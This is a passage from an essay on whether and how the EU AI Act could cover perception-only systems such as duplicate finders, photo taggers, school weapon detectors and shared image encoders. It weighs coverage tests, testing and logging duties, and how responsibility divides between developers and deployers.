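The argument for exempting perception-only systems concerns the middle factor: if a model takes no action, its failures should rarely lead to harm. That may not be enough to justify an exemption, because the lender in the example loses $225,000 on every 1,000 applications even with human review.

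Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations tend to spend too much on improving models and too little on controlling what happens to the models' outputs. The formula doesn't support this by itself, because halving any one factor halves the expected loss, so the choice of which to reduce depends on the cost of reducing it. Their main case study also counts against their claim. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. They estimate that better controls would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing to $45 million.

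Nobody has yet validated the formula against a large set of incidents. For Knight Capital, Srivastava and Sah assumed a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm, then worked backwards to a failure probability of 98%. One accident can't confirm those numbers. Srivastava and Sah say a proper test would need more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, and a count of the systems in use. Most incident databases don't record how automated a system was when it failed.

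The formula also assumes that the failure rate doesn't depend on how people use the model. Retraining on staff corrections can break that assumption because it changes the model. And because the formula calculates an average, it can't detect the main harm from shared encoders, which is that several employers can wrongly reject the same people. For a given number of mistakes across five employers, the expected loss is the same whether the mistakes fall on different people or the same ones, unless someone decides to count a person's fifth rejection as worse than their first.

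The three factors are still useful as a checklist. A vendor who claims an exemption because "a human decides" has estimated only one of them, and a buyer can ask for evidence for that estimate and for estimates of the other two.

### Four systems, five tests

The tests give different results for these four products, none of which acts by itself. The first marks duplicate documents in visa applications. The second labels pictures in a personal photo library so that the owner can search for "beach". The third looks for guns in school camera footage and alerts staff. The fourth is an image encoder that its supplier sells to many companies.

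| Test | Duplicate finder | Photo tagger | Weapon detector | Image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it act? | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Purpose, under the EU draft | Exempt | Exempt | Generally exempt | Depends on how the supplier markets it |
| Influence on the outcome | Exempt if officials still see every page | Exempt | Covered | Unknown until someone builds a product |
| Severity and reversibility | Exempt if officials still see every page | Exempt | Covered | Depends on the worst product built on it |
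| Shared by many pipelines | Covered only if many agencies use it | Covered if the test counts users | Covered if many schools buy it | Covered |

The first test exempts everything, so it can't separate these systems. The influence and severity tests distinguish the photo tagger from the weapon detector, but neither gives a clear answer for the encoder before someone builds a product on it. The sharing test does, although a version that counted users would also cover the photo tagger, whose mistakes usually just prevent someone from finding a picture.

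The harm a duplicate finder does can depend on whether it hides duplicates or only marks them. The European Commission regards marking exact duplicates in visa files as a narrow procedural task, provided the software doesn't hide documents or rank them by usefulness. Suppose a vendor adds an embedding model to catch near-duplicates, and it matches an applicant's March and April bank statements because they look almost identical. If the official still sees both, the mistake wastes a few seconds. If the software hides one, the applicant seems to have left out a month of records and might be refused a visa.

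A photo tagger can also change category without any change to its code. If police use it to search a suspect's phone for pictures of drugs, a wrong label could affect an investigation. The developer couldn't reasonably have tested for this when it sold the tagger for holiday albums, so the duty to test should fall on the police force that put it to a new use.

These tests work better in sequence than as alternatives. Before sale, a developer can identify the worst act that the system's advertised uses could lead to. If that act is trivial, as with the photo tagger, the developer can stop there. If not, buyers can measure influence in a trial and reassess severity whenever they change who receives the output. The sharing test is mainly useful for components such as encoders, which have no single use to assess.

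### Duties suited to perception models

A system that fails these tests doesn't necessarily need every duty the AI Act places on high-risk systems. The Act's lowest tier covers all systems the other tiers leave out, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the law only encourages voluntary codes of conduct for that tier. A system that fails the tests could instead have a short list of duties, stricter than voluntary codes but lighter than the full high-risk requirements.

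| Duty | Failure it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on the population of use | Shortcuts and distribution shifts | Conditions that nobody included in the test |
| Reporting error rates by group | Frequent false matches for one group, hidden by a good average | Differences in groups too small to measure |
| Telling customers about model updates | An old threshold that no longer suits the new model | Faults in the original version |
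| Logging outputs and what people did with them | Feedback loops, and cancelled alerts that people still act on | Missed cases, unless someone follows up cases without alerts |
| Abstaining when unsure | Guesses about blurred, dark or unfamiliar images | Errors the model makes confidently |
| Reporting incidents | Rare faults that each customer sees only once | Harm that nobody traces to the software |

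Some of this testing is easy. In the imaginary school system, 7,000 cameras make 7 million checks a day. To show with 95% confidence that the detector raises fewer than one false alert per million checks, the school system needs about 3 million independent checks without a false alert. It could reach that number in half a day by running the software without sending alerts to anyone. But images from a single afternoon look much alike, so a sensible trial would last longer and include winter coats, sports equipment and evening events.

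Measuring how often the detector misses guns takes more work, because someone has to carry replicas past the cameras. If the detector missed 30 of 300 staged passes, its true miss rate under those conditions would probably be between 7% and 14%. That range is narrow enough for a school to decide whether it can do without metal detectors.

Notice of updates matters because a threshold is specific to one model. Sandireddy's two smoke detectors needed quite different thresholds to meet the same limit on misses. If a supplier replaced one with the other and the customer kept the old threshold, the software could miss more fires without any visible fault. Changing an encoder can cause worse problems because two versions usually produce embeddings that aren't comparable. A face matcher that compared new photographs with a gallery embedded by the old version could return meaningless scores. Hsu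 and colleagues would suspend a bank agent's reliability claim after such a change until someone had retested the agent.

Abstention works only if people can tell whether a system couldn't see or found nothing. A gun detector normally gives no alert in either case. It could warn staff when a camera is too dark to use, but that wouldn't help if a gun never came into view, as at Antioch High School. Users also need practice with such messages, since the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment didn't always treat a deferral as neutral.

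Incident reports are most valuable when they reach the supplier. If 300 school districts each have one false alert about a crisp packet, each may dismiss it as a fluke, but a supplier that receives all 300 reports has good reason to retrain the model. Reports should also record what people did after the alert, since the same misreading could lead to a glance at a screen or an armed response.

### The case against wider coverage

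Most classifiers are harmless, such as those that filter spam, sort fruit, focus cameras, suggest words or identify birdsong. If a rule covered every perception system, most of the work of complying with it would therefore go into harmless products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it covered 100,000 classifiers at €10,000 each, for a total of €1 billion. If only 1,000 of them could do serious harm, that would be €1 million for each one worth examining. Real costs would depend heavily on the duties imposed, but the European Parliament and Council found that complying with the AI Act cost more than expected, which is a reason to doubt optimistic estimates.

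A fixed cost also hurts small developers most. A large company can spread €10,000 over a million customers, but a volunteer who gives away a birdsong identifier can't. Some small developers would withdraw their products, leaving customers with fewer suppliers. Heavy regulation could therefore lead more customers to rely on the same models, which regulators should worry about.

Delaying a system's use can also do harm. If a review had kept California's smoke-detection software out of use in 2024, crews would have learned of hundreds of fires later, and some would probably have spread further. Harrison.ai made a similar argument about the shortage of radiologists. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people an unavailable tool would have helped. Liu and colleagues concede that their strict scoring could discourage useful products such as ambient voice technology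 in Britain's National Health Service, which they say greatly improved efficiency despite its high-risk features.

More paperwork may not produce more safety. Paz argues that companies learn to satisfy formal categories while leaving the underlying harm in place, and that the firms most able to comply may be the best at managing appearances. A regulator that receives 100,000 files will not read most of them carefully, including those about weapon detectors.

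These are strong reasons to exempt photo taggers and most duplicate finders completely, but they are much weaker objections to a rule that begins with the worst likely act, because that rule would already exempt nearly all the harmless products. The wildfire example also depends on how the review works. Running the software alongside ordinary fire reporting during the trial would provide evidence of its errors while still warning crews about fires.

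### Should the duties belong to whoever uses the system?

Opponents of wider coverage can accept all these duties and still argue that the deployer should bear them, since it chooses the threshold, knows the local population and decides who receives an alert. A developer can't prevent a school from sending unverified alerts to armed police. Srivastava and Sah suggest dividing liability along similar lines, with the developer mainly responsible for the failure rate and the deployer for whether failures lead to harm. Hsu and colleagues also insist that a vendor's test can't replace an assessment of the system as a particular bank has set it up.

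Deployers often can't inspect the model. A school district can test a weapon detector on pictures and count its mistakes, but it usually can't see the training data, find out which encoder the detector uses or learn what went wrong at other schools. The bank in the SCHUFA case couldn't explain the credit score it relied on. The European Commission encourages buyers to check the EU database of exempted systems, but entries no longer have to give the provider's reasons for the exemption, and most weapon detectors wouldn't be listed.

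Leaving all testing to deployers can also cost more. Suppose 500 districts buy the same detector and a full test costs €40,000. Testing separately would cost them €20 million in total. If the developer instead spends €400,000 on a thorough test and each district spends €5,000 checking local conditions, the total is €2.9 million. These numbers are invented too, but when many customers share a model, repeating the same laboratory work for each one is wasteful. The districts would still need local checks, because the developer's test can't show how the cameras perform in their corridors or whether their principals notice a cancellation.

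For the weapon detector, the developer should measure and disclose error rates, announce updates and collect incident reports. The district should set the threshold, test the whole alert procedure and record what happened. Both need to know the false positive rate at the threshold in use, but neither can calculate it alone if the developer hides the model's performance and the district hides its settings.

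An encoder's supplier can't test every product that other companies might build with it, and making the supplier liable for all of them could end the free release of useful models. The supplier can still describe the encoder's training data, publish known weaknesses, number its versions and give customers somewhere to report faults. A company that turns the encoder into a weapon detector would then have to test that product, but it would know more about the encoder it was using.
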